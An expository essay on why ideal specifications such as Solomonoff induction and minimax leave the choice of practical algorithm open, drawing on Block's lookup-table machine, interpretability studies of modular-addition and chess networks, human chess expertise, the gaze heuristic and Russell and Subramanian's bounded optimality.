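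Similar forecasts don't show that two predictors use the same procedure. Even if Solomonoff's predictor does well because it weighs every hypothesis, and a successful program makes similar forecasts, it doesn't follow that the program succeeds by weighing hypotheses too. Nor does it follow that the program would do even better if it weighed more of them.

Very different algorithms can produce the same behaviour. Suppose an ideal Bayesian predicts the tosses of a coin with an unknown bias, and starts out treating every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n tosses with k ones, averaging over its updated beliefs about the bias gives a probability of exactly (k + 1)/(n + 2) that the next toss is a one, which is Laplace's rule. The table compares three programs after 300 tosses with 210 ones.

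| Program | What it stores | Probability for another 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Looks up the answer for each possible record of tosses | about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries | 0.699 |
| Counts ones and tosses, then applies Laplace's rule | two whole numbers | 0.699 |
| Averages three biases: 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 | three weights | 0.500 |

The third program follows the ideal's procedure with fewer hypotheses, and its forecast is poor. The counting program's forecast matches the ideal's exactly, though it never considers any biases. A builder who picked the program whose procedure most resembled Bayesian averaging would therefore get the worst forecaster.

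### A machine that looks up every answer

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, gives a famous example of good behaviour without good reasoning. Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. He imagined programmers listing every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. Each time the person types again, the machine finds a conversation that begins with everything typed so far and prints the line that follows.

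This machine would pass an hour-long test of conversation, but Block thought it had "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of the pun. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it.

Block's argument does not require an intelligent machine to think as people do. He also imagined Martians who behave like us but whose minds work differently, as if a designer had made other engineering choices, and he thought it would be chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. For example, one designer might have a machine reason directly with English sentences, while another might have it translate them into a logical language first, which simplifies the rules of inference but adds the work of translation. So his argument rules out at least one kind of processing and leaves many others open.

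*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects to the argument, contending that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, shows its lack of intelligence. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, questions whether the machine lacks intelligence at all. If scientists had a working computer model of a human mind, nobody would need to think up the replies. An automatic procedure could transform the model step by step into a table with the same replies, much as a compiler rewrites a program to make it faster. McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the original model should also grant them to the table.

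Whether or not the table thinks, it is too large to build. McDermott estimates that a table for about fifty exchanges would have some 10^17,500 entries, even if the judge mostly has to use common words. Much simpler tasks have the same problem. If an agent observes one bit per second, there are 2³⁰⁰ possible histories after five minutes, so the table needs about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries for the last second alone.

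Ngo's *Against strong bayesianism* uses a version of Block's machine that contains the best action for every sequence of inputs that takes less than a million years to observe. It would act exactly like an ideal superintelligent agent for a million years, but studying it would teach us little about advanced AI, because it doesn't do anything like reasoning. Ngo thinks the ideal Bayesian misleads us in the same way, because it simulates every possible universe instead of thinking.

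One reader objected that a thought experiment can teach us something without being realistic. The reader also pointed out that Block had used the machine to make much the same point as Ngo. Ngo then withdrew a criticism of Block but kept the comparison with Bayesian reasoning.

The comparison is only partly fair, because a builder can scale down Bayesian averaging but not a lookup table. If we delete half the predictors from a mixture, its regret bound still holds for the rest, whereas a lookup table with half its entries deleted has no output for the deleted histories. But a scaled-down mixture can still forecast badly, as the average of three coin biases did.

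### What a specification leaves open

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can explain a brain or a machine. The *computational* level covers what the system computes and why. The *algorithmic* level covers how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps that lead from one to the other. The *implementational* level covers the physical parts that carry out these steps. A cash register, for example, adds prices. It may represent them in decimal or binary, which have different rules for carrying digits, and it may run on gears or transistors.

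Solomonoff induction is a theory at the computational level. It assigns a probability to every sequence of observations but gives no practical way to calculate it. A builder has to choose at the algorithmic level. As Russell and Subramanian put it, "it is over programs that designers have control".

Infinitely many programs compute any computable function, if only because we can always add steps that don't affect the output. These programs can differ enormously in how much computation they need. For example, two programs might return the same sorted list when given about a million numbers. One repeatedly finds the smallest number left and adds it to the end of a new list, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. The other sorts pairs, merges them into sorted groups of four, then eight, and so on, which takes about 20 million.

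They also leave different partial results if we interrupt them. Halfway through its comparisons, the first program has put the smallest 29 per cent of the numbers in their final places. Halfway through its rounds of merging, the second has about a thousand sorted groups of about a thousand numbers each, and perhaps no number in its final place. Someone who urgently needs the ten smallest numbers should therefore use the first program, even though it is far slower at sorting the whole list. The specification "return the numbers in order" gives no reason to prefer either program.

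Russell and Subramanian identify a similar gap in much of AI theory. They call a system *calculatively rational* if it eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started deliberating. A chess program can meet this standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Their agent functions avoid this problem because a late action counts as a different action.

Programs can also give the same output on every tested input and differ on the next one. The lookup table for 300 coin tosses gives the same forecasts as the counting program until the 301st toss. After that toss, the table has no entry, but the counting program still gives a forecast.

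### Acting as if

Many defences of Bayesian rationality rely on *representation theorems*. The best known is from 1954. Leonard Savage proved that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy certain consistency conditions, we can assign a probability to each event and a value to each outcome so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected value. The person acts *as if* they were calculating expected values. Sunehag and Hutter reached the same type of conclusion when they derived Solomonoff induction from their four demands.

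These theorems construct the probabilities from the preferences and don't show that the agent computes with them. Suppose a program values money in proportion to its amount and will pay up to 30 dollars for a ticket worth 100 dollars if it rains. We can assign it a probability of 0.3 for rain, but it might either store the number 0.3 and multiply or store a list of ticket prices to accept. The counting program likewise acts as if it were averaging over infinitely many coin biases.

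If an agent's choices violate one of these conditions, then no assignment of probabilities and values fits them, and we can rule out every program that correctly calculates expected values from fixed probabilities and values. We can do this without looking inside the agent. Consistent choices in a finite number of tests rule out much less, since the agent may be inconsistent in cases we didn't test.

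The same asymmetry limits what tests of Bayesian updating can establish about language models. They can learn a pattern from examples in their prompt without any change to their internal settings, which researchers call *in-context learning*. To test whether this learning follows Bayes's rule, we could show a model ten coin tosses, seven of them ones, and ask for the probability that the next is a one. A Bayesian who starts with all biases equally likely would answer 8/12, or about 0.667. If the model matched the Bayesian's answer on every record we tried, it might be averaging over biases, counting, or doing something else with the same result.

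The wrong answer would not show that the model isn't Bayesian, because it might have started with a different prior. We can partly avoid this difficulty by rearranging the tosses. If a Bayesian assumes the bias is fixed, the order of the tosses makes no difference, whatever its prior over biases. Suppose the model answered 0.80 when the ones came last and 0.55 when they came first; no prior over fixed biases could produce both answers. But a Bayesian who thinks the bias may change should give recent tosses more weight, as the mixture that allowed for switching did. A failed test therefore rules out only the combination of Bayesian updating and particular assumptions about the data.

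### Networks that give the same answers

Researchers can examine the inside of small neural networks to see how they reach their answers. A popular task for this is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock face, where 10 + 3 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of 12 and compared two designs. One had ordinary *attention*, a component that lets a network adjust how it combines its inputs depending on what they are. The other had constant attention, so it always combined them in the same way. Both learned to answer every problem correctly.

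Both networks represented the numbers as points on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the network with ordinary attention used a method they call the Clock. It adds the angles of the two points, which requires multiplying their coordinates. They concluded that the other network used a method they call the Pizza, which finds the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the sum from the slice of the circle that the midpoint is in, without any multiplication.

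The Pizza method has a weakness, which is easiest to see on a clock face with a radius of 1.

| Numbers | Correct answer | Clock: total angle | Pizza: distance of midpoint from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 90° | 0.97 |
| 1 and 5 | 6 | 180° | 0.50 |
| 10 and 3 | 1 | 30° | 0.26 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 | 240° | 0 |
| 2 and 8 | 10 | 300° | 0 |

The last two pairs have different sums but the same midpoint, so the Pizza method can't distinguish them. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close. The network made up for this by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so pairs that were nearly opposite on one circle were closer together on another.

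Zhong and colleagues then removed some of the circles. With three left, the network with ordinary attention still got every answer right, while the one with constant attention got 91.4 per cent right. With only one left, the constant-attention network got 32.8 per cent right, and its accuracy fell to zero for pairs a certain distance apart. Tests of the complete networks' answers would have shown no difference between the two.

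Which method a network learned depended on details of its design. When Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention, networks switched abruptly from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at a higher strength. Only about 34 per cent of their one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. The rest used other methods, most of which remain unexplained.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later disputed whether these are really two algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, they argue that both methods are versions of a single strategy, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Similarly, each group of neurons narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the correct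 answer is the one that all the groups support. They compare this strategy to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, re-examined trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both the Clock and the Pizza network, the inputs to a group of first-layer neurons formed the flat disc that the Pizza method predicts, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

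If the critics are right, Zhong and colleagues misdescribed how one of their networks works. But this doesn't change the measured accuracies, and two networks that share an algorithm under an abstract description can still respond very differently when cut in the same way. Whether two programs run "the same algorithm" depends on how detailed the description is, and a builder who expects to shrink a network needs enough detail to predict what it will then get wrong.

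Programs that give the same output for every possible input can still differ in ways that matter later. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) studied small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows the network's output for every input. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a project in which people bred pictures by selecting the ones they liked. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, to train another network to draw the same skull.

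Kumar and colleagues also displayed each neuron's activity as a picture, and the pictures from the two networks were very different. The bred network built the skull from reusable parts, with features such as symmetry represented in one place. In the trained network, information that belonged together was split between unconnected neurons, while features that should have been independent interfered with each other. They compare this to messy software full of copied code. When they varied individual connections, the more orderly networks were much better at producing meaningful variations of their pictures.

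They suspect that large AI models have the same disorder and that it makes learning new things harder, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It used tiny networks with one picture each, and the two methods differed in more than one respect, since Picbreeder had no fixed target and also let the networks grow. The experiment does show that two networks can give identical outputs on all inputs and still respond differently when someone alters them. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

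### When matching outputs is enough

A builder choosing between two finished programs can ignore how they work if both give the same answers on time, on the machine in question, for every input they will ever receive. This also requires that both stay within the builder's memory and energy limits, and that nobody plans to modify them. Programmers often replace one sorting routine with another under these conditions.

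The inner workings matter when one of these conditions fails. Someone who wants to run a network on a smaller device needs to know what it will lose, as the experiments with circles showed. Someone who wants to train it further needs to know whether changing one skill will damage others. And if the tests covered only a small fraction of the possible inputs, as they nearly always do, the builder needs a reason to expect the program to handle the rest.

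A builder who hasn't written the program yet has no outputs to compare. An ideal that specifies only outputs can't supply the procedure, but it can provide answers to check against when the problem is small. Ngo notes that researchers can calculate the optimal table of actions for some tiny environments. Similarly, a builder could work out the exact Bayesian forecast for each of the 1,024 possible records of ten coin tosses and compare a fast program's forecasts with them. This could expose an error in the program, but it wouldn't show that the program also works for a record of a million tosses, because that depends on how the program calculates its forecasts.

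## What chess and other expert skills show

nostalgebraist compares a strong chess player with a rule that combines the moves of every possible player. The two often choose the same move, because the rule gives most weight to strong players, who often agree. But a beginner couldn't learn to play from the rule, which works only because some of the players it includes already know how. This comparison provides much of the support for the argument that a search over all strategies doesn't tell an agent which one to run.

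One reader objected that nostalgebraist had chosen the wrong ideal. For this reader, the ideal for chess is a search through every possible continuation of the game, which a player can cut down by considering only three or four moves at each turn and looking four or five moves ahead. Another reader made the same point, saying that nobody can carry out the full search, called *minimax*, but that searching a few moves deep and estimating the value of the resulting positions works well. nostalgebraist answered, as with the series for pi, that some truncations work better than others, and the fact that they all truncate the same ideal can't explain why.

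Even consulting many players can work on a small scale. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár, 2025) describes earlier research in which a network trained to predict the moves in a large collection of human games played better than any of the players in it. The network may have averaged out their individual mistakes. Like the mixture of three forecasters, it drew on a limited pool that somebody else had supplied.

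### Shannon's design

Minimax gives a finished game a value of +1 if White won, 0 if it was a draw and −1 if Black won. Any earlier position takes the highest value among the positions one move later if it is White's turn, and the lowest if it is Black's. Working backwards from the end gives every position a value. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated that there are about 10¹²⁰ ways a typical game could go. A machine that examined one every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

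Shannon proposed stopping the search after a few moves and scoring the positions reached. His example formula gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It subtracts half a point for each weak pawn and adds a tenth of a point for each available move. The program then passes these scores back up the tree as minimax does.

In his smallest example, White has three possible moves, and Black has three replies to each. If Black chooses the best reply, White's moves lead to scores of +1, −7 and −6. The other scores in the table are invented.

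| White's move | Scores after each of Black's replies | Score if Black replies best |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +4 | +1 |
| B | −7, +5, +2 | −7 |
| C | +2, −6, 0 | −6 |

White should play A. Shannon's program would score all nine positions to find this out, but *alpha-beta pruning*, which several researchers discovered independently over the following years, needs only six:

1. It scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees White at least +1.
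2. It scores the first reply to B at −7. Black could choose this reply, so B can't be worth more than −7. Since A is already better, the program skips the other two replies.
3. It scores the first reply to C at +2, which doesn't rule C out. The second reply scores −6, so C is also worse than A, and the program skips the last reply.

In deeper trees, the program tracks two numbers, alpha and beta, the best results that White and Black can already guarantee. It stops searching a line of play as soon as one player would have reason to avoid it.

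The savings depend on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had examined B, then C, then A, it would have scored all nine positions. With 30 legal moves per turn, a search of three moves by each side reaches 729 million positions. Alpha-beta needs to score only about 54,000 of them if it always examines the best move first.

The rule for passing scores back and the proof that alpha-beta never changes the result of the search both come from the ideal, but the scoring formula does not. Minimax gives every won position the same value, so a perfect player has no reason to prefer an extra queen to a barely sufficient advantage. Shannon's formula measures how easily a fallible player could win from a given position, which the ideal ignores. He warned against using it in the middle of an exchange, when White may be a queen ahead for just one move.

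The ideal also doesn't specify which moves a program can risk ignoring. Shannon distinguished Type A programs, which examine every move to a fixed depth, from Type B programs, which examine only the moves that look important. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Claude Shannon*, early programmers preferred Type B, but from the 1970s faster machines and better algorithms made Type A stronger. Most programs today are closer to Type A but still search some moves more selectively. Both types are truncated versions of minimax, and programmers learned which was better by building them.

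### When looking further ahead makes things worse

In the early 1980s, the computer scientists Dana Nau and Don Beal independently discovered that deeper minimax search gives worse results in infinitely many games, as Zuckerman et al. recount. Beal had built a simple mathematical model to analyse minimax. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, he was surprised to find that the values passed back up the tree were less reliable than direct estimates.

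A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose every position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the player whose turn it is. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent. The program's estimates are wrong 10 per cent of the time. It can either estimate the current position directly or search ahead, estimate the positions it reaches, and work back from those estimates. The table compares two extreme games. In one, wins and losses are scattered at random, with about 62 per cent of positions won at every depth. In the other, the winner is fixed from the start, whatever moves are made, and is equally likely to be either player.

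| Moves searched, counting both players' | Error rate if results are scattered | Error rate if the same player always wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 12% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 16% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 19% | 0.3% |

In the scattered game, a won position often has only one winning move, and a single wrong estimate can make the program miss it. In the other game, a won position has two winning moves, so the program gets the position wrong only if it misjudges both. The choice of move never affects who wins that game, so nobody would need a program to play it. Chess is somewhere in between, because a player who is a queen ahead will usually still be winning after most sensible moves.

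Nau tested this explanation with a game in which two players take turns cutting a board of marked squares in half and discarding one part. The mark on the last square decides the winner. Searching deeper led to worse moves when the marks were random, but not when he generated them so that nearby squares tended to agree. Judea Pearl, another computer scientist, pointed out that some lines of play in chess end early in checkmate, so a deeper search replaces some of its estimates with certain results. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) attributes the problem to the way the models represent errors. Its model uses real numbers instead of only wins and losses, and the problem disappears when the errors are modelled appropriately.

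These explanations are compatible, and they all depend on facts about the game or about how the estimates go wrong. Zuckerman et al. note that programs that search deeper have almost always played better in popular games such as chess and checkers, although no theoretical model had supported the general belief that deeper search helps. Minimax guarantees the best result when the search reaches the end of the game. If the search stops earlier, we need evidence from the particular game that searching one move deeper will help.

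### How people choose moves

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while choosing a move. In a 1946 book, he reported that grandmasters found better moves than weaker experts but didn't search noticeably deeper. Even the best players rarely considered more than about a hundred positions before moving. De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to reconstruct it from memory. The strongest players placed about 93 per cent of the pieces correctly, and ordinary club players about half.

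William Chase and Herbert Simon developed this experiment in 1973 with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After the players looked for five seconds at positions from real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master correctly placed about 16 pieces, the club player about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged at random, the master did no better than the others. Chase and Simon concluded that masters recognise familiar groups of pieces, which also suggest good moves. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin estimated that a master knows between 10,000 and 100,000 such groups.

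Later research corrected both findings. In 1996, Fernand Gobet and Simon reviewed experiments with random positions and found that stronger players remember them slightly better. Chase and Simon had tested too few people to detect such a small difference. Neil Charness and others found that stronger players search deeper, at least up to a point. Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet reported in 2004 that skilled players search more, and deeper, when a position requires it. In 2012, Jerad Moxley and colleagues used a chess program to rate the moves players preferred at the start and end of their deliberation. Both experts and weaker players chose better moves after thinking longer.

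So human players do search ahead and pass values back, but they examine only a tiny part of the tree. Minimax describes this search, but not how a master knows which few moves deserve attention. The memory experiments suggest that this knowledge comes from long experience of real games, but they don't prove it, because a good memory for chess positions could also be a by-product of skill.

### Catching a ball

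A fielder running to catch a high ball could in principle estimate its speed and direction, calculate where it will land and run there. The physicist Seville Chapman pointed out in 1968 that a much simpler method would work. Suppose a ball flies straight towards a fielder at a horizontal speed v and there is no air resistance. If the fielder is standing where it will land, the tangent of the angle at which they look up at the ball (its height divided by its horizontal distance) is gt/(2v) after t seconds, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, so the tangent rises at a constant rate. The table shows its value for a ball that stays in the air for four seconds and has a horizontal speed of 15 metres per second.

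| Where the fielder stands | After 1 second | After 2 seconds | After 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the landing point | 0.33 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| 10 metres too far back | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| 10 metres too far forward | 0.42 | 0.98 | 2.94 |

A fielder who runs forward when the ball's rise in view slows down, and back when it speeds up, will reach the ball without knowing where it will land. In a simpler version, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer calls the *gaze heuristic*, the fielder waits until the ball is high and then runs so that the angle of gaze stays constant.

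Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes filmed skilled fielders in the 1990s and found that they ran in a way that kept the tangent of the ball's elevation angle rising at a nearly constant rate, as Chapman's rule predicts. They were usually still moving when they caught the ball, whereas someone who had calculated the landing point could have run there and waited. In 2009, Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren changed the flight of virtual balls in mid-air and found that people's movements fitted Chapman's rule better than a prediction of the landing point or a rival visual rule.

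The main objection is that this doesn't show people manage without prediction in general. Cricket batsmen have much less time, and Michael Land and McLeod found that they look ahead to where the ball will bounce. In 2016, Boris Belousov and colleagues calculated the best policy for a simulated catcher with imperfect vision and delayed reactions. When the catcher had time to keep watching the ball, its best policy behaved like the simple rules in the literature. With less time or different levels of noise, predicting the ball's flight worked better.

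This result gives some support to both sides of the dispute about ideals. The rule works without following the ideal's procedure, so it would be a mistake to judge fielders by how much of the ball's path they calculate. But Chapman found the rule by analysing the physics of the problem, and Belousov and colleagues showed when to expect it to fail. Their standard was the best policy for a catcher with particular limits, which is more relevant to a fielder than the best policy for a catcher without limits.

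### Chess networks that play without searching

Programs can now play chess well without explicit search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million adjustable numbers to estimate the probability of winning after each legal move. It plays the move with the highest estimate, without examining the opponent's replies. In fast games against people on the chess website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

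Against other programs on the same site, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that people may resign lost games that programs would play out, that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely than people do. *CHSM8* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about ratings. It tested three sizes of this network against the chess program Stockfish and rated the one with 136 million parameters at 2584 and the largest at only 2505, the reverse of their order in the original tournament.

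The network also depends indirectly on search, which was done before its games instead of during them. Stockfish generated the training data by searching for 50 milliseconds on each of about 15 billion moves, or about 24 years of computing in total. In a tournament, Stockfish with the same 50 milliseconds per move was rated 2711, and the network was rated 2299. With that gap, we would expect the network to score about one point in every twelve games against Stockfish.

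One of the network's weaknesses illustrates Shannon's point about perfect players. The training data gave every position with a forced checkmate a winning probability of 100 per cent, however long the checkmate would take. Training therefore did not favour quick wins, and the network sometimes switched between winning plans until it drew or even lost. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move when the network's top five moves all seemed certain to win.

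A network might learn to look ahead internally, even without an explicit search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, tested this on a network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that normally combines a network with search. They used 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In each, they altered the network's internal activity at the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply. This reduced the odds of the correct first move enough to lower its probability from, say, 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Altering most other squares had much less effect. A simple program could also predict the player's second move from the network's activity with 92 per cent accuracy.

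Jenner and colleagues chose difficult puzzles in which look-ahead was likely, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found weaker traces of moves up to seven ahead, counting both players' moves, and signs that the network considers alternative lines. The results varied greatly with the type of position.

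A network that looks ahead can find the correct move and still not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, identified thousands of puzzles in which the middle layers of Leela's network favoured the correct move but the final layers replaced it, often with a safer one. They recovered 71.7 per cent of these solutions by steering the network away from safer moves. The network's estimate of who was winning also favoured the correct move in 97 per cent of these puzzles, so an explicit search one move deep using those estimates would have ranked it above the move the network chose. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, describe a position in which a Leela network gave a pawn capture a probability of 35.8 per cent and an immediate checkmate only 28.8 per cent.

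Networks that play without search have continued to improve. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes one that was rated 2466 in a tournament where the largest network from Ruoss and colleagues was rated 2299. The new network used about a third as much computation per move. Its design helps it represent how pieces move across the board, an inductive bias that comes from knowledge of chess and not from minimax. The same design also made the full Leela program, which uses search, more than 100 points stronger.

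Search still adds a great deal of playing strength. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a program's rating rose from 1,658 without search to 3,251 with 100,000 search steps per move, though the last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish and Leela, which both search, were rated 3,652 and 3,444 on a list for computer programs in April 2026. These ratings come from different groups of opponents, so we can't compare them directly with those on Lichess.

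### From known rules to an unknown world

In chess and in catching a ball, the ideal theory gave a relation that a limited agent can use one step at a time. Minimax relates the value of a position to the values of the positions that follow it, and physics relates the angle of gaze to the landing point. Both relations help in designing methods that work, so the ideal is more useful here than nostalgebraist's comparison suggests. But much of the rest came from experience, including which moves to examine and how to score the resulting positions.

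Solomonoff induction also contains a usable relation, the rule for updating the weights in a mixture. But chess provides two things that a forecaster usually lacks. The first is a set of known rules, which lets a chess program work out exactly which position follows each move. A forecaster has to learn what follows what, and mistakes add up when it plans with an imperfect model. If each predicted step is right 95 per cent of the time and errors are independent, all ten steps in a chain are right only about 60 per cent of the time.

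Even within chess, a program with the rules built in has an advantage when conditions change. Mészáros and colleagues trained a network on Stockfish's moves and entered it in tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish. The network came third of six in ordinary chess, but fifth when the pieces on the back row started in a random order. Stockfish searches the same way wherever the pieces start, whereas the network was trained on ordinary games.

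A program that has to learn the rules can still use search. Google DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of chess by playing against itself and searched within that model, and it played about as well as a similar program that searched with the real rules. But MuZero could practise in millions of games with fixed rules and clear results.

Chess also lets programmers compare a method with the ideal directly. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, so a programmer can count how often a scoring formula or a network gets these endings wrong. Programmers can't compare a method with Solomonoff's predictor this way, because no program can compute its forecasts.

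## Choosing the best program instead of the best action

If no program can compute the ideal, a theorist can redefine the ideal as the best program that the machine can run. Some program always meets this standard, because the best program is one that the machine can run.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon began this line of work in the 1950s under the name *bounded rationality*. Instead of searching for the best option, he proposed *satisficing*, which means setting an *aspiration level*, looking at the options one at a time, and taking the first that reaches it. Someone selling a house might accept the first offer above £300,000 without waiting for others. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) describes how Simon later shifted attention from whether an outcome is optimal to whether anyone could carry out the process that leads to it. In 1971 the statistician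 I. J. Good proposed "type II rationality", which, unlike satisficing, still requires the best choice but counts the time and effort of deliberating against it.

Russell and Subramanian compare four standards that a designer might aim for.

| Standard | What it requires | A chess program that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | the best action at every moment | always plays the strongest move in time |
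| Calculative rationality | eventually, the action that was best when deliberation began | finds the right move but may lose on time |
| Metalevel rationality | for each decision, the best combination of computations and action | examines whichever positions lead it to the best move before the time limit |
| Bounded optimality | the best program that the machine can run | scores at least as many points as any other program on that computer |

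Russell and Subramanian read Good's type II rationality as the metalevel standard, which ignores the time an agent spends choosing its computations. If a chess program has time to examine 1,000 positions, working out which thousand would be most informative could easily take longer than examining them. Simon's satisficing doesn't have this problem, but Russell and Subramanian point out that it gave designers no general method. Researchers could sometimes calculate the best aspiration level, but only for an agent whose design was otherwise fixed.

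Bounded optimality applies to the whole program. Let M be a machine, E a range of environments with a probability for each, and U a utility function that scores everything that happens in an environment. V(l, M, E) is the average score of program l running on M, with each environment weighted by its probability. A program is *bounded optimal* if

V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that M can run.

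The definition needs no separate penalty for thinking time, because a program that thinks for too long acts late and scores lower. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2^(2²⁶) programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian write that they cannot yet say which one plays the best chess.

Limits can also change which behaviour is best. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. If the game is repeated and perfectly rational players know the number of rounds, they will betray each other in the last round, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman proved that players with limited memory can reach a stable arrangement in which they mostly cooperate.

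### Sorting letters before the next one arrives

Russell and Subramanian worked out bounded-optimal programs for a machine that sorts letters into bins by postcode. It has to act on each letter before the next one arrives, or the letters jam. Its programs are sequences of decision procedures, each with a running time and a quality, defined as the probability of choosing the right bin. When a signal warns that the next letter is coming, the machine acts on the best recommendation it has so far.

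If the time available is known, the best program is the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. If each second of thinking reduces the value of the result by a fixed amount, the best program is the procedure with the highest quality after subtracting that loss. When the deadline is uncertain, running several procedures in turn can be better, because a quick one provides an answer in case the deadline comes early.

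In their small example, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The signal is equally likely to come at any time in the first ten seconds. If the machine runs the 2-second procedure and then the 5-second one, it has no answer for the first two seconds, an answer of quality 0.2 for the next five, and one of quality 0.5 for the last three. Its average score is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The table gives the scores of all the sensible programs, both for this case and for one in which the signal may take up to twenty seconds.

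| Procedures run, in order | Signal within 10 seconds | Signal within 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 2-second | 0.160 | 0.180 |
| 5-second | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 7-second | 0.210 | 0.455 |
| 2-second, 5-second | 0.250 | 0.375 |
| 2-second, 7-second | 0.210 | 0.455 |
| 5-second, 7-second | 0.250 | 0.455 |
| all three | 0.250 | 0.435 |

Several programs tie for first place in each column. Running only the 5-second procedure is among the best choices in the first column but 18 per cent below the best in the second, although the machine and its procedures are the same in both.

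The full simulation used 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds, and letters arrived at random intervals. The one-second network was assumed to be 59 per cent accurate, the three-second one 93 per cent and the five-second one 99 per cent. Both the best sequence of networks and the best single network did the most useful work at about six letters a minute, and at that rate the sequence did about 7 per cent more on the same hardware. When letters arrived more slowly, the sequence did better because it rejected fewer of them, since a fast network had usually produced some answer by the time the signal came. In another test, with an average of 20 seconds between letters, the sequence's lead over the best single network grew as the intervals became more variable.

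Forty networks can form about a trillion sequences, even if we count only those in order of increasing quality. But the gain from adding a network to a sequence depends only on the sequence's latest network and the time used so far. A program can therefore fill in a table of the best sequence for each combination of the two, which takes about a million steps. This works because the running times are small whole numbers. Russell and Subramanian also report John Binder's result that if the algorithm can only look up deadline probabilities one at a time, the number of look-ups grows exponentially in the worst case.

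### One program for every deadline

A program that is exactly optimal on one machine may not be on a slightly different one, and exact optimality is hard to prove for anything complicated. Russell and Subramanian therefore define a weaker property. A program is *asymptotically bounded optimal* if there is a fixed number k such that, in all sufficiently complex environments, its worst-case performance on a machine k times as fast is at least as good as any other program's on the original machine. The program may need faster hardware to match its competitors, but the speedup it needs does not keep growing as environments become more complex.

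They use this definition to build a program for unknown deadlines. It runs the best program for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then for four, eight and so on. If the deadline comes just before 15 seconds, the eight-second program has not finished, so the machine acts on the answer from the four-second program. Four seconds is slightly more than a quarter of the time that has passed. The fraction is more than a quarter whenever the deadline comes, so a machine four times as fast fully makes up for not knowing the deadline.

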